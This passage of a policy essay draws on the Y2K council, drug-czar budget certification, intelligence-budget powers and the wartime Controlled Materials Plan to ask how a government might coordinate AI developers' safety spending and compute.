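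The Council had no enforcement power, but some of the bodies working alongside it did, so disclosure was not entirely voluntary. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that the law against fraud covered what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. The Senate Special Committee judged that there was too little time for regulation from above, except in industries such as finance that were already highly regulated.

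Elsewhere, the Council relied more on publicity. In July 1998 it and the National Governors' Association invited every state's Y2K coordinator to a meeting. Koskinen reasoned that a state without a coordinator would quickly appoint one, since nobody wanted to be seen without a plan. From January 1999 the Council published quarterly assessments of the main sectors. The oil and gas industry feared that the public would panic if it admitted it was only 40% finished. Koskinen replied that people would trust an honest low figure, and would later believe the industry when it said the work was done.

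Industries also checked one another. Banks assessed the telephone companies, telephone companies assessed the power companies, and power companies considered both banks and telephone companies as possible sources of failure. A bank with perfect software still needed electricity and a working telephone network, so it had a reason to press its suppliers even if no government told it to.

### Why the holders complied

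For most large organisations, the benefit of the repairs ($b$) exceeded the cost ($c$), so they needed no penalty. A bank that left its systems unrepaired risked losing the ability to process payments on a date everybody knew, and other banks' repairs could not prevent this. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, began work in 1989 because its long-range calculations had already hit the fault. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that without enough management attention, programmes would stop and managers would have to answer for it.

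The remedy was also known. Koskinen called it "relatively straightforward" and described the difficulty as one of management. Staff had to find and correct the dates in millions of lines of code, then test each program and its connections with other systems. A tester could set a date in 2000 and see whether the program still worked, so an outsider could check a repair without judging anyone's intentions.

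The Council was needed despite this strong self-interest, because many organisations did not know they stood to gain from the repairs. In July 1998, with less than 18 months left, Koskinen said that many small and medium-sized companies had not begun to pay attention. Governments were no different. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K that December, and Koskinen guessed that half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had mounted a serious national effort.

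The Council's publicity therefore made managers see a greater benefit, and public grades and sector reports made refusing embarrassing. The liability law, the emergency fund and new software that partly automated the repairs lowered the cost. These effects are hard to separate. OMB's reporting also predated the Council, so Koskinen can't take credit for the whole rise from 21%.

### Whether the threat was real

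On 2 January 2000 Koskinen said nobody had reported any major problems in the United States or the rest of the developed world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). People were already calling the effort an overreaction. If they were right, the lack of major problems proves little about coordination, because there would have been none anyway.

Events abroad support the sceptics. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per head than the United States, and many countries started late, yet the Senate Special Committee found surprisingly little disruption outside America. Experts had also exaggerated the danger from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2–3% would fail, but an analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%.

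The committee nevertheless concluded that the spending was necessary. It argued that countries that started late had used the tools and experience of those ahead of them, and had probably done more repairs in the last two months than observers noticed. Some switched to manual operation for the new year, and others turned back their computers' clocks, which only postponed the problem. The United States also had a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more interconnected than most.

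Some American systems failed. The Department of Defense could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and did not fully restore the ground station until 3 January. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with dates in 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded their systems. These failures are good evidence that the fault was real, but they don't show that it would have caused a catastrophe without repairs. Koskinen and the committee were defending their own work when they called the effort worthwhile.

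The objection applies more to the amount of money spent than to the coordination. A coordinating authority needs organisations to move their staff and money when it asks, and these organisations did so before anyone knew how the new year would turn out. But they acted because they believed a failure would hurt them. If they overestimated the danger, the Council had an advantage that a coordinating authority would lack against an equally serious threat that fewer people believed in.

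### Which conditions hold for AI safety work

In its comments on GAO's review, OMB expressed doubts about using the approach elsewhere. It pointed out that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline and needed no long-term research. It considered Y2K much simpler than computer security, where the threat changes rapidly. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but argued that central leadership would help with other problems too. Neither agency was discussing AI, but the differences OMB listed apply to AI safety at least as strongly.

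AI developers have no shared deadline for their safety work. Much of that work is research whose results nobody can promise, such as finding out how models work internally. A developer has some interest in safety because it may lose customers or face lawsuits if its model fails. But it bears only part of the harm from neglecting safety, since a serious accident could also injure people who never dealt with the company.

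Outsiders with access to an AI model can test it for a particular dangerous capability, but a good result does not show that the model is safe, whereas a correct date shows that a Year 2000 repair worked. Outsiders also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, as Gan stressed, so a public report card on safety resources would be much harder to compile than OMB's table of repaired systems.

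The law on sharing information looks easier to apply to AI. Competing developers may have similar legal reasons to keep quiet about faults in their models, and a law limiting their liability for sharing such information could be useful even without a deadline or a known fix. In 2000, Congress was already considering a computer security bill modelled on the Y2K law.

Computer security is also a rough test of how well the same agencies managed without Y2K's advantages, because security work had no fixed deadline and no permanent fix. In September 2000, nine months after the agencies had almost finished their Y2K repairs, GAO reported that 24 of the largest had significant security weaknesses, including poor controls over access to sensitive systems and data. But the missing deadline may explain only part of the difference. The agencies were also short of money for security, and the Council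 had closed at the end of March, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported. GAO complained that nobody had since provided comparable leadership across the government.

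## Budget review by the drug czar and the Director of National Intelligence

Koskinen could embarrass an agency that fell behind on its repairs, but he had no formal say over its budget. American law gives two other coordinators a say over budgets, although the agencies they coordinate hold most of the money. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), known as the drug czar, judges whether agencies are requesting enough for drug programmes. The Director of National Intelligence, a post that Congress created in 2004, puts together the national intelligence budget and can move some of the money afterwards.

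### From an agency's draft to the president's budget

Congress set up the drug office in 1988 to write a national strategy and coordinate the agencies that carry it out. These agencies range from the Coast Guard to the Bureau of Prisons, and many work mainly on things other than drugs. Congress gave them about $17.9 billion for drug control in fiscal 1999, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (1999), which covers all of that year's certification process.

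The process began in February 1997, 20 months before the fiscal year, when the drug office published its strategy. In late June it told Cabinet members which programmes to fund. Over the summer, agencies sent their draft budgets to both the drug office and their own departments. The office replied with letters naming the programmes that needed more money before it would certify the budgets. In the autumn the departments submitted revised budgets to the drug office and OMB, and the drug office sent most of its certification letters in late November. OMB announced its preliminary decisions on 25 November, the drug office appealed against some of them, and the president settled the final amounts in December. He sent his budget to Congress in February 1998, and Congress could then change any figure in it.

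The drug office's analysts considered whether a draft budget fitted the strategy, covered the programmes in the guidance and requested enough money for them. GAO described this as a subjective assessment, and the office's own staff called it a collective opinion in memorandums, not a technical analysis. The check on funding detects only requests that are too small, but the office's budget director said in GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) that agencies that fight the supply of drugs frequently requested more than the strategy needed. Certification can catch an agency that neglects the shared goal, but it is little help in deciding which of two well-funded programmes should have the money.

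If the director refuses to certify a budget, he has to name the programmes or the amount that would make it adequate. Under the 1988 act, the head of the department "shall comply" before submitting the budget to OMB. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) explains that the office also sends Congress a copy of its refusal. Although the act's wording sounds like an order, the largest department in the government disputed it in 1997, and the director had to take his case to the White House.

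### The Defense Department's drug budget in 1997

On 8 August 1997 the drug czar, Barry McCaffrey, wrote to William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, that he would certify the department's drug budget only if it funded two programmes, one to reduce coca growing in the Andes and one against trafficking from Mexico. The department answered on 26 August that it could not add the money yet, because Congress had not passed the previous year's budget. Officials also said that the department had no legal authority for some of the work.

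The Pentagon's preliminary drug budget for fiscal 1999 was $809 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight* reported that the Pentagon planned to keep spending at that level, but GAO puts the fiscal 1998 budget at $848 million, so the draft was a $39 million cut.

On 24 September McCaffrey asked for another $141 million, which would have brought the total to $950 million. He wanted $75 million of it for the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard's drug work, $24 million for Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean. He met Cohen and Cohen's deputy, but they did not agree. On 6 November he publicly refused certification.

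Cohen replied the same day that the amounts were excessive. He wrote that the department already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico and would find it hard to spend more, and that it could not expand its work in the Andes until Congress authorised this. His spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, told reporters that the National Guard programme was already adequate, that the Mexican training programme had been unable to make good use of all its money, and that stopping smugglers in the Caribbean was a job for customs agencies and the Coast Guard. An unnamed official at the drug office gave the Los Angeles Times a more political reason for the office's refusal, saying "We're doing this to make a point".

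Some of these objections were serious. McCaffrey could require a department to request money, but he could not give the department legal authority or trained people. If Bacon was right about the Mexican programme, a larger request would have satisfied the drug office without producing much more drug control.

The day after his refusal, McCaffrey wrote to senior officials in the administration and in Congress. According to *Drug Control Chief Won't Let Pentagon Just Say No*, a news report preserved by the Media Awareness Project, no drug czar had refused to certify a whole department before. The report described President Clinton's awkward choice between backing his drug czar, which would confirm the office's influence over spending across the government, and backing his Secretary of Defense.

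McCaffrey appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December the department announced that it would support more money for drug control, and later that month it agreed with OMB on $883 million. The increase included about $75 million for three of McCaffrey's four programmes. The department also agreed to put $15 million of expected savings towards the fourth, which was the National Guard's. McCaffrey therefore got a little over half of the $141 million, or nearly two thirds including the savings.

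The department might have added some of this money anyway. In September it had told McCaffrey that it might provide more for drug control once it settled its overall budget with OMB, which it normally did in late December. But in November Cohen had called the demand excessive, and a few weeks later his department put money into programmes that McCaffrey had named. The refusal and the appeal are the most likely explanation for at least part of that change.

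Congress then went further than the president, appropriating $895 million and adding $42 million in emergency funds. The total of $937 million was only $13 million short of McCaffrey's original figure. McCaffrey can't take all the credit for this either, because in October 1998 Congress passed a law partly to make the Pentagon give drug work a higher priority. He shared that goal, but he and the administration opposed the law, partly because they thought Congress was trying to micromanage the strategy.

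### How often certification changed spending

GAO tracked four budgets through the same cycle. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Fiscal 1998 budget | Autumn draft for 1999 | Amount certified | President's request | Fiscal 1999 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 773 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
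| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | 1,320 | 1,438 | 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Department of Defense | 848 | 809 | Refused | 883 | 937 |

Defense was the only one of the four for which the president requested more than the autumn draft, but it was also the only one whose draft was below its 1998 budget. The president's request for Defense was about 4% above its 1998 budget, compared with increases of 5% for the Drug Enforcement Administration, 11% for Customs and 3% for the substance abuse agency. McCaffrey's refusal seems to have brought Defense into line with the rest, which is weaker evidence for the power of a refusal than the increase over the draft suggests on its own.

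In October 1997 the drug office drafted a letter refusing to certify the substance abuse agency's budget and demanding at least $450 million more, mostly to expand treatment. The agency's parent department, Health and Human Services, disagreed about how many people were going without treatment and how best to fund treatment. After two meetings, and before the office had formally refused, the department added $192 million and sent OMB an amended budget, a step agency officials called unusual. The drug office certified the new figure about a week later.

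OMB kept the extra treatment money but cut other parts of the agency's drug budget. The president's request was $270 million below the certified amount, and even below the draft that the drug office had found inadequate. GAO concluded that certification did not increase the president's proposed budget for three of the four agencies. All four received more when Congress decided their budgets.

The office's early record is more favourable. In 1990 it sent two departments letters marked "draft", warning that it would refuse certification, and in 1991 it sent them to five, including the same two. Both times, according to GAO, every department that received a letter raised its drug budget and won certification. The second year's increases totalled $105.3 million, less than 1% of a federal drug budget of about $12.2 billion, although that amount could have mattered a lot to a small programme.

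The office also formally refused two agency budgets in those years. After it rejected the tax service's request in 1991, the Treasury added almost $15 million and 100 full-time posts for drug investigations. In 1992 the office rejected the budget of the agency then responsible for drug abuse and mental health, partly because funding for one grant programme was not keeping up with inflation. Yet in 2011 the office's officials told GAO that it had refused only one budget in its history, the Department of Defense's for fiscal 1999. They may have been counting only whole departments. If agencies are counted too, the office refused at least three budgets in its first 23 years.

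These figures count the requests that rose and don't show whether any money moved. An agency that expects the drug office to demand an increase can leave a popular programme out of its first draft and restore it as a concession. Nothing in the three audits shows that agencies did this, but agencies have an incentive to, and the drug office would struggle to detect it.

### Powers the office left unused

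The office has other powers over budgets besides certification. In 1999 an agency needed the office's approval to shift more than $5 million of drug-control money from one purpose to another. The director could also transfer up to 3% of one agency's drug-control budget to another agency, and issue a "funds control notice", an instruction on how an agency may spend money it already has.

By 1999 the office had never made such a transfer or issued a notice, and its officials could not recall turning down an agency's request to shift money. A transfer needed the consent of every agency involved, so the power was almost useless against an agency that objected. The officials told GAO that they preferred to negotiate, because even recommending a transfer could damage relations with the agencies. They still thought it useful to be able to issue notices, because agencies would then take their recommendations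 more seriously.

Relations with some departments were already poor. In 24 of the 28 interviews GAO held at Education, Justice, and Health and Human Services for its 1993 audit, officials complained about conflict with the drug office, and some accused the office of micromanagement. Defense officials had no such complaints, perhaps because the office hardly affected them. One of the drug office's budget officials said it had little influence over Defense's drug budget.

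The drug office can see drug spending more clearly than Tenet could see spending on al-Qaeda. Each agency must account for its drug money every year, and its inspector general must check the account at least every three years, although agencies with small drug budgets can get an exemption. Both the agencies and the office have to decide what counts as drug spending, such as how many of a ship's days at sea to include. AI developers face a similar problem when they label compute as safety or capability work.

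The office has reacted mildly when agencies break the reporting rules. ONDCP's *National Drug Control Budget 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2026) lists the Defense Security Cooperation Agency as having submitted neither its accounts nor its budget report. ONDCP said it would work with the department to achieve full compliance the next year. It rated another Pentagon office medium in the report's table but low in the text, where it marked part of the return noncompliant. The rating is a weak sanction because readers can't tell which grade applies.

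### The Director of National Intelligence

Tenet's 1998 directive had exposed the weakness of his post. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 abolished that post and created a director of national intelligence who does not also run the CIA. The director issues budget guidance, then "develops and determines" a single budget for the National Intelligence Program, which covers intelligence work that serves the whole government. The president receives this budget with any comments from department heads.

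This changes who has to raise a dispute. The drug czar must object if an agency's drug request is too low, whereas the intelligence director decides what the intelligence budget request will be, and a department head who dislikes it must complain to the president.

After Congress has appropriated the money, the director can also move some of it between programmes. OMB must approve the transfer, the director must consult the departments affected, and the money must go to a higher-priority activity. The act also capped what the director could take from a department or agency in a year without its head's consent. The total had to be under $150 million and under 5% of that body's national intelligence funds, and the transfer could not end a programme to buy equipment. The two ceilings are equal for an agency with $3 billion in these funds, while for one with $10 billion the $150 million ceiling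 limited the director to under 1.5% without consent.

With OMB's approval, the director could transfer staff between agencies for up to two years, under procedures agreed with the department heads. A new national intelligence centre could receive up to 100 people from other agencies in its first year.

These powers are modest but greater than Tenet's, because a director who stays below the ceilings does not need the Secretary of Defense's agreement. They also exceed those of the drug czar, who needed consent for every transfer.

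The Defense Department still houses the NSA, the imagery agency and the agency that builds spy satellites. The Secretary of Defense also draws up a separate budget for military intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence only participates in that process. Defense appropriations still include much of the money for national intelligence. James Clapper, who became director in 2010, wanted to move that money into a separate account, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates agreed in principle, but Congress did not make the change.

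Section 1018 of the act protects the departments more broadly. It required the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the director's use of his powers "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. This gave a Secretary of Defense grounds to resist almost any unwelcome instruction. In 2008 President George W. Bush revised the executive order on intelligence to require agencies to carry out the director's directives. A department head who believed that a directive violated Section 1018 could still take the matter to the director, the National Security Council or the president.

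In March 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction warned President Bush that the agencies would sooner or later try to get around the new director, and that only the president's determined support would stop them. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in some foreign capitals, a role that had belonged to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, resisted, and the White House sided with him. Blair left office in May 2010. Although the dispute was not about money, it shows how quickly a coordinator's formal authority shrinks when the president supports the other side.

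The detailed intelligence budget is secret, so outsiders can't measure the effect of the director's budget powers as well as auditors measured the drug czar's. They can read in the law what a director may do, but not how often directors have overruled a department or come close to the transfer ceilings.

### Presidential backing and timing

Budget review can be seen as a real source of influence, because a department that resists may have to defend itself to the president. It can also be seen as a threat with too many drawbacks to carry out often. The small number of refusals to approve budgets does not show which view is right. Refusals would be rare if agencies feared them, because the threat alone would be enough, and they would also be rare if agencies ignored the threat because reviewers seldom carried it out.

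The seven draft letters are better evidence, because each department raised its request after receiving one. They support the view that review has real influence, but only over requests and only by small amounts. The drug office's reluctance to use its transfer power supports the other view. It needs the agencies' cooperation every year, and frequent quarrels as public as the one in 1997 would put that cooperation at risk.

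The force of a threat to refuse certification depends on presidential backing, because a refusal passes the decision to the president and OMB rather than blocking the budget. If Cohen had been sure that Clinton would reject the demand, he could have ignored McCaffrey with little risk. If he expected Clinton to grant about half of it, the $75 million he conceded was roughly what he stood to lose by taking the dispute to Clinton. Nobody has shown what Cohen expected, but the settlement is what one would predict if neither man was sure whom Clinton would back.

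The office's influence also changes with administrations. In the autumn of 1992, with a new president about to take office, it certified the agencies' budgets but generally not the departments'. The next year the new administration proposed to cut its staff from 112 to 25. McCaffrey had a stronger position because the drug czar belonged to the Cabinet from 1993 to 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role in Federal Drug Control*. Even so, when his office appealed in December 1997 for another $719 million across several agencies, Clinton, who supported the drug strategy but had other uses for the money, approved an extra $100 million for the office to help allocate.

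The drug office must receive a department's budget early enough to change it. In December 1991 it received the Defense Department's drug budget only after the Secretary of Defense had approved it, and complained of a "last minute, very rushed" review. The next year the department promised a draft in August but delivered it in October, about two weeks before the secretary approved it. GAO recommended an August deadline. In 1997 the department sent its preliminary figures in late August, which gave McCaffrey time to make a demand, refuse certification and appeal before the budget closed in December.

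Reviewing an early draft also has a drawback, because the department can say the draft is unfinished, as Defense did in 1997. The drug office rejected the draft anyway, because the final version would have arrived too late to influence the president's decisions.

The coordinator can also be late. In 2010 the drug office published its strategy three months after the legal deadline and issued its funding guidance in June. Three of the six agencies that GAO questioned said this was too late. In three of the previous five years, two of them had to send draft budgets to their departments before the guidance arrived. The office promised to issue it earlier. But in the 2026 review, nine bureaus, including six in the Department of Homeland Security, still failed the test for submitting their summer budgets on time.

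Officials at three of the six agencies also found it difficult that the drug office set priorities without recommending what to cut in return. Tenet's call for "no resources spared" did not say what to cut either. In June 2010, the drug office, OMB and the White House domestic policy staff told agencies to identify the cuts themselves, during a three-year freeze on much domestic spending. OMB's name on the guidance strengthened it, but the agencies still had to decide which of their own programmes to cut to fund the increase.

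## Allocating scarce metals in wartime under the Controlled Materials Plan

In 1942 the American armed services had almost unlimited money. Congress appropriated nearly $100 billion for the war in about six months, so reviewing the services' budgets would have restrained them very little. But they were short of metal, and over the next year the War Production Board, a civilian agency, gained some control over them by deciding how much steel, copper and aluminium each could have.

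President Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942 and gave all its powers to the chairman, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears. The other members only advised Nelson. He could set the production and procurement policies of every federal department. According to *Industrial Mobilization*, a later account of the American war economy, the Board could also compel any producer to accept war orders and requisition any property the war effort needed.

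Nelson nevertheless left the Army and Navy to place their own contracts. According to *Defensive War*, part of the official history by the Bureau of the Budget (then the White House budget office), he thought a new buying organisation would slow production and that he could not recruit the right people for it. By April he had also given up the right to clear military contracts in advance, and the services were issuing their own priority ratings. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later argued that he could have avoided many of his difficulties by taking over procurement. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) are more sympathetic in *The Paradox of Planning*, because the Board had no staff who could evaluate so many contracts.

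### Why priority ratings failed

Priority ratings set the sequence in which manufacturers had to fill orders. A-rated orders came before B-rated ones, and each letter had ten subdivisions. Officers tended to give every contract the top rating, A-1, because they risked blame if a contract ran late but risked nothing by rating it too high. A contractor could then attach the same rating to any material he thought he needed. This *priority inflation* continued after officials split A-1 into ten grades in November 1941, and the AA and AAA ratings they added later filled up too.

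In an invented example, the Army, the Navy and the merchant shipbuilders each send a mill a top-rated order for 50 tonnes of steel, and the mill has only 100 tonnes. The mill must serve all three before anyone else, but the ratings don't show which of them should wait. Filling the orders by date would leave the last customer with nothing, however urgent its need. Dividing the steel equally would give each customer 33 tonnes, and perhaps nobody could finish anything. A new, higher rating would help only until all three had it, because ratings put orders in sequence but don't limit their total.

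In the first half of 1942 the armed services placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the economy had ever produced in a year. Merchant shipbuilders took steel that the Navy needed, and the Navy took aluminium needed for aircraft. Some locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Officials called a priority rating a "hunting license" because it entitled the holder to look for metal that might not be available.

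### The dispute over what the economy could produce

In January 1942 the Board calculated that the services' production programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, but estimated that the economy could produce only about $40 billion. Actual production exceeded this estimate by about 10%, which was still far less than the services had asked for. The programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, about $45 billion more than the economy could produce, according to *Full Tide of War*, the next part of the official history.

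The excess did more than disappoint the services. Factories that start more goods than they can finish tie up metal in half-built products, and they make the easy items faster than the hard ones needed to make those items useful. In some shipyards the Board found steel that the builders could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed steel for anti-submarine escorts. In 1942 many supply officers were trying to complete goods that would then have sat in storage for two years.

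Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and the economist Simon Kuznets, who ran its research, made the case for cuts in a report that September. According to HistoryNet, the report delighted Nelson and infuriated General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service, and the two sides argued for two weeks. The military then accepted that its goals should not be far above the estimated maximum. Nelson agreed to a new system for distributing materials, involving both soldiers and civilians. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) dates a key decision on the number of men under arms to after this dispute.

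With Roosevelt's backing, Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to revise their programmes. The Army's supply programme for 1942 had been $62 billion in February. By 12 November it was down to $31 billion, about what the factories delivered that year.

Nelson had good reason to leave the choice of cuts to the Chiefs. Metal used for bombers could not go into tanks, so a chairman who decided each service's share would have decided what kind of war to fight. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a later chapter of the official history, says that he would in effect have become commander in chief. He could tell the services that their plans called for more than was available without claiming to know more about strategy than they did.

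### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Board was already trying to replace ratings with a scheme in which manufacturers applied to Washington for materials and the Board decided what each plant could buy. Large companies and the Army considered this unworkable. In September 1942 Nelson appointed Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the services' joint munitions board, to run materials policy. Eberstadt brought the rival groups together behind locked doors, along with British advisers who had experience of rationing steel. They produced the Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on 2 November. The plan took effect partly on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July.

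The Plan began with lists of the steel, copper and aluminium that went into one unit of each product. Subcontractors sent their lists to the main contractors, who added their own needs and passed the totals to the government agency buying the goods, known as a *claimant agency*. Each claimant agency then submitted its requirements to the Board. There were seven of these agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments and the office that represented civilian needs. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) counted fourteen by August 1943.

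A committee at the Board compared the requirements with the expected supply and fixed each agency's total for the quarter. An agency that received less than it wanted chose which of its programmes to postpone or shrink. Each agency divided its total among its main contractors and gave each contractor an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors. The last firm in the chain sent a mill its number with an order for metal, and the mill reported the shipment to the Board. Manufacturers of common parts, who sold to many customers, got their allotments directly from the Board.

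In the invented example, the Board might allot 40 tonnes to the Army, 35 to the Navy and 25 to the merchant shipbuilders. The tickets then add up to the 100 tonnes that exist, and nobody can create more by calling an order urgent. Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

The Board therefore only needed the mills to refuse orders that came without an allotment, and it could prosecute mills that didn't. It never had to punish the Navy for exceeding its total. Under the Plan, an agency that ignored its limit ran out of metal, whereas a coordinator who relies on fines or budget cuts has to act after a holder disobeys.

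The Plan was also less centralised than the earlier scheme, which had covered a much longer list of materials and tried to settle the needs of every plant from Washington. Eberstadt controlled three metals and left the details to the agencies and their contractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff see this as a retreat from planning and an admission that officials could not manage production in detail.

### Inflated requests and unused allotments

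The Board's figures for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, show how far requests exceeded supply. Steel is in millions of short tons and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies' requests | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
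| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies expected the Board to cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed. They requested 27% more carbon steel than the expected supply, and the Board granted about 85% of what they requested. It still issued tickets for about 9% more steel than there was, perhaps to press the mills to produce as much as possible, but this excess was modest compared with the excess of priority ratings in 1942.

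The aircraft programme shows how an agency could get round the Plan. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that distributed aluminium parts to aircraft makers overstated its needs. When the Board gave it less than it requested, it should have cut the number of planned aircraft, but for the first two quarters it did not. According to one history of the Board, the office kept "a double set of books". The Board could count the aluminium leaving the mills, but it relied on the claimants to report how much each product required.

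The last column of the table shows that agencies passed on only 91–96% of their allotments, and contractors probably ordered less from the mills than their allotments allowed. Some agencies may have kept a reserve, which would suggest that metal was scarce. Others had overstated their needs, changed their plans or found other supplies. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take the unused allotments as a sign that there was nearly enough metal by then, since people rarely fail to use an allotment of something they badly want.

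### Did the Plan increase production?

Many historians have credited the Plan with an enormous increase in American arms production. The Board's index of munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices, and the journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the Plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". However, the Plan came fully into force halfway through 1943, so that year's figure includes about six months of output from before then.

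In Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly data, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943. They tested the output of each type of weapon for sudden changes in growth. Output of most types began to grow faster in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and more slowly in late 1943 or 1944. Ammunition output sped up again in February 1943, two months before the Plan started. In a regression that allowed for unemployed workers returning to work, the Plan had no statistically significant effect on total munitions or on any category. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, because orders fell.

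The Plan may have made better use of metal without raising output much. Steel stocks at the merchant shipyards reached their lowest point in August 1943, as one would expect if the Plan discouraged hoarding. But they had been falling since May, and they soon rose again.

The timing is strong evidence against the claim that the Plan won the war. It also makes the Plan weaker evidence about what a coordinating authority can do. The armed services did come to work within totals that a civilian board had set, which they had not done in early 1942, but if metal was no longer very scarce, they gave up little by doing so. The painful cuts came in the autumn of 1942, before any mill had seen an allotment number, and Nelson got them by showing that the programmes were impossible and securing the president's support.

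### Why the Board needed a higher arbiter

By then, many programmes were shorter on components than on metal. A shipyard could have all its steel and still be waiting for valves or motors, which the Plan did not ration. Manufacturers still supplied components under the old ratings, and those with too many top-rated orders filled them by date. In one dispute over components, William Jeffers, who ran the synthetic rubber programme, had to settle for 43.6% of what he wanted, according to Time's *Business Struggle for Power*.

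The Board responded in February 1943 with an order that let it approve and freeze delivery schedules for the scarcest parts. In June it added a voluntary scheme to trace each part to the ship or tank that needed it, and in September it made the scheme compulsory. It dropped the compulsory version the following February because of the paperwork. Metals had been easier to control because every product needed them and they came in relatively few forms.

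The Board was also divided. Eberstadt controlled materials, and Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, controlled production schedules, which depended on materials. In February 1943 Nelson moved several divisions from Eberstadt to Wilson and then dismissed Eberstadt, before the Plan that made him famous took effect.

The War Department had challenged Nelson's powers almost from the start. His staff could check whether the Army wanted too many spare parts for a given number of tanks, but even senior officials usually did not know the military plans the tanks were for. In 1942 the War Department began to drill for oil in northern Canada and build a pipeline and refinery, to supply the Alaska highway in case of Japanese attack. It later turned out that the department had not considered cheaper alternatives. The Board was in a weak position to object because it could not judge how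 likely such an attack was.

Roosevelt finally put a higher authority over all of them on 27 May 1943, when he created the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes. Byrnes had left the Supreme Court the previous autumn to run economic policy from the White House. He could settle disputes between agencies and issue directives they were required to carry out. He began with a staff of 10, while the Board had about 20,000 people. The Board still calculated allocations, and Byrnes decided the disputes that its calculations could not settle.

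Byrnes met resistance too when he told the buying agencies to set up panels to review their purchases. The Army needed a second instruction, and the Navy delayed for months. The Navy appealed directly to Roosevelt, who had a special relationship with it, but he forwarded its memoranda to Byrnes to answer. The Army at first refused to show military information to civilians on its panel, but gave in when Byrnes said he would take the matter to the president. Roosevelt had also given Nelson wide powers, but backed him less consistently.

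### Could AI chips play the part of steel?

Advanced chips resemble wartime metals in that every frontier developer needs them and none makes its own supply from scratch. Production is even more concentrated than steelmaking was, since one foundry in Taiwan makes almost all the chips behind leading models. A government that controlled its output could allot chips much as the Board allotted steel. The United States still has some powers of this kind under a 1950 law that carried them into peacetime, but it does not govern Taiwan. It could more easily apply these powers to the American companies that design the chips or rent them out. Developers might then look for capacity in other countries, whereas a wartime contractor had almost nowhere else to get steel.

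Chips also last for years. A shipyard needed new steel for every ship, so it depended on the Board again each quarter, whereas a developer would keep the chips it already had if a government withheld new ones. Withholding them could still quickly affect a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the capacity it would otherwise have added could soon have made up most of what it used.

Developers rent much of their compute, so an allotment of chips would have to follow the rental contract from the cloud company to the developer, as the wartime allotment followed the contracts from the Navy down to a subcontractor. An allotment that stopped at the owner of a data centre would not determine who used the chips.

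In such a system, telling safety research from capability research is again harder than measuring total compute, which a data centre's operator can do by recording how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

The Board had a similar difficulty with its claimants' estimates, but it could eventually compare the aluminium an office had received with the aircraft the factories produced. Safety research has no equivalent of the list of metal that went into one aircraft. A year of experiments may produce one important result or none, so an inspector can't infer from the results how much compute a developer used.

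Even perfect records of the new chips would leave a loophole. Suppose a developer already uses 10,000 chips for safety research, and the government allots it 50,000 new ones on condition that it uses 10,000 of them for safety. The developer could move its existing safety work to the new chips and give the old ones to its capability researchers. It would then meet the condition while doing no more safety research than before. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover all the developer's compute, as the AI Futures Project's proposed percentage for safety could. The authority would then have to check how the developer uses all of it.

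A government could avoid part of this problem by reserving chips for its own AI testing centre or for university laboratories, whose staff would decide how to use them. The wartime Office of Civilian Supply similarly requested metal for households and other civilian users, who had no procurement officers of their own. The testing centre and laboratories would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and they would need experienced staff, who may be as scarce as valves were in 1943.

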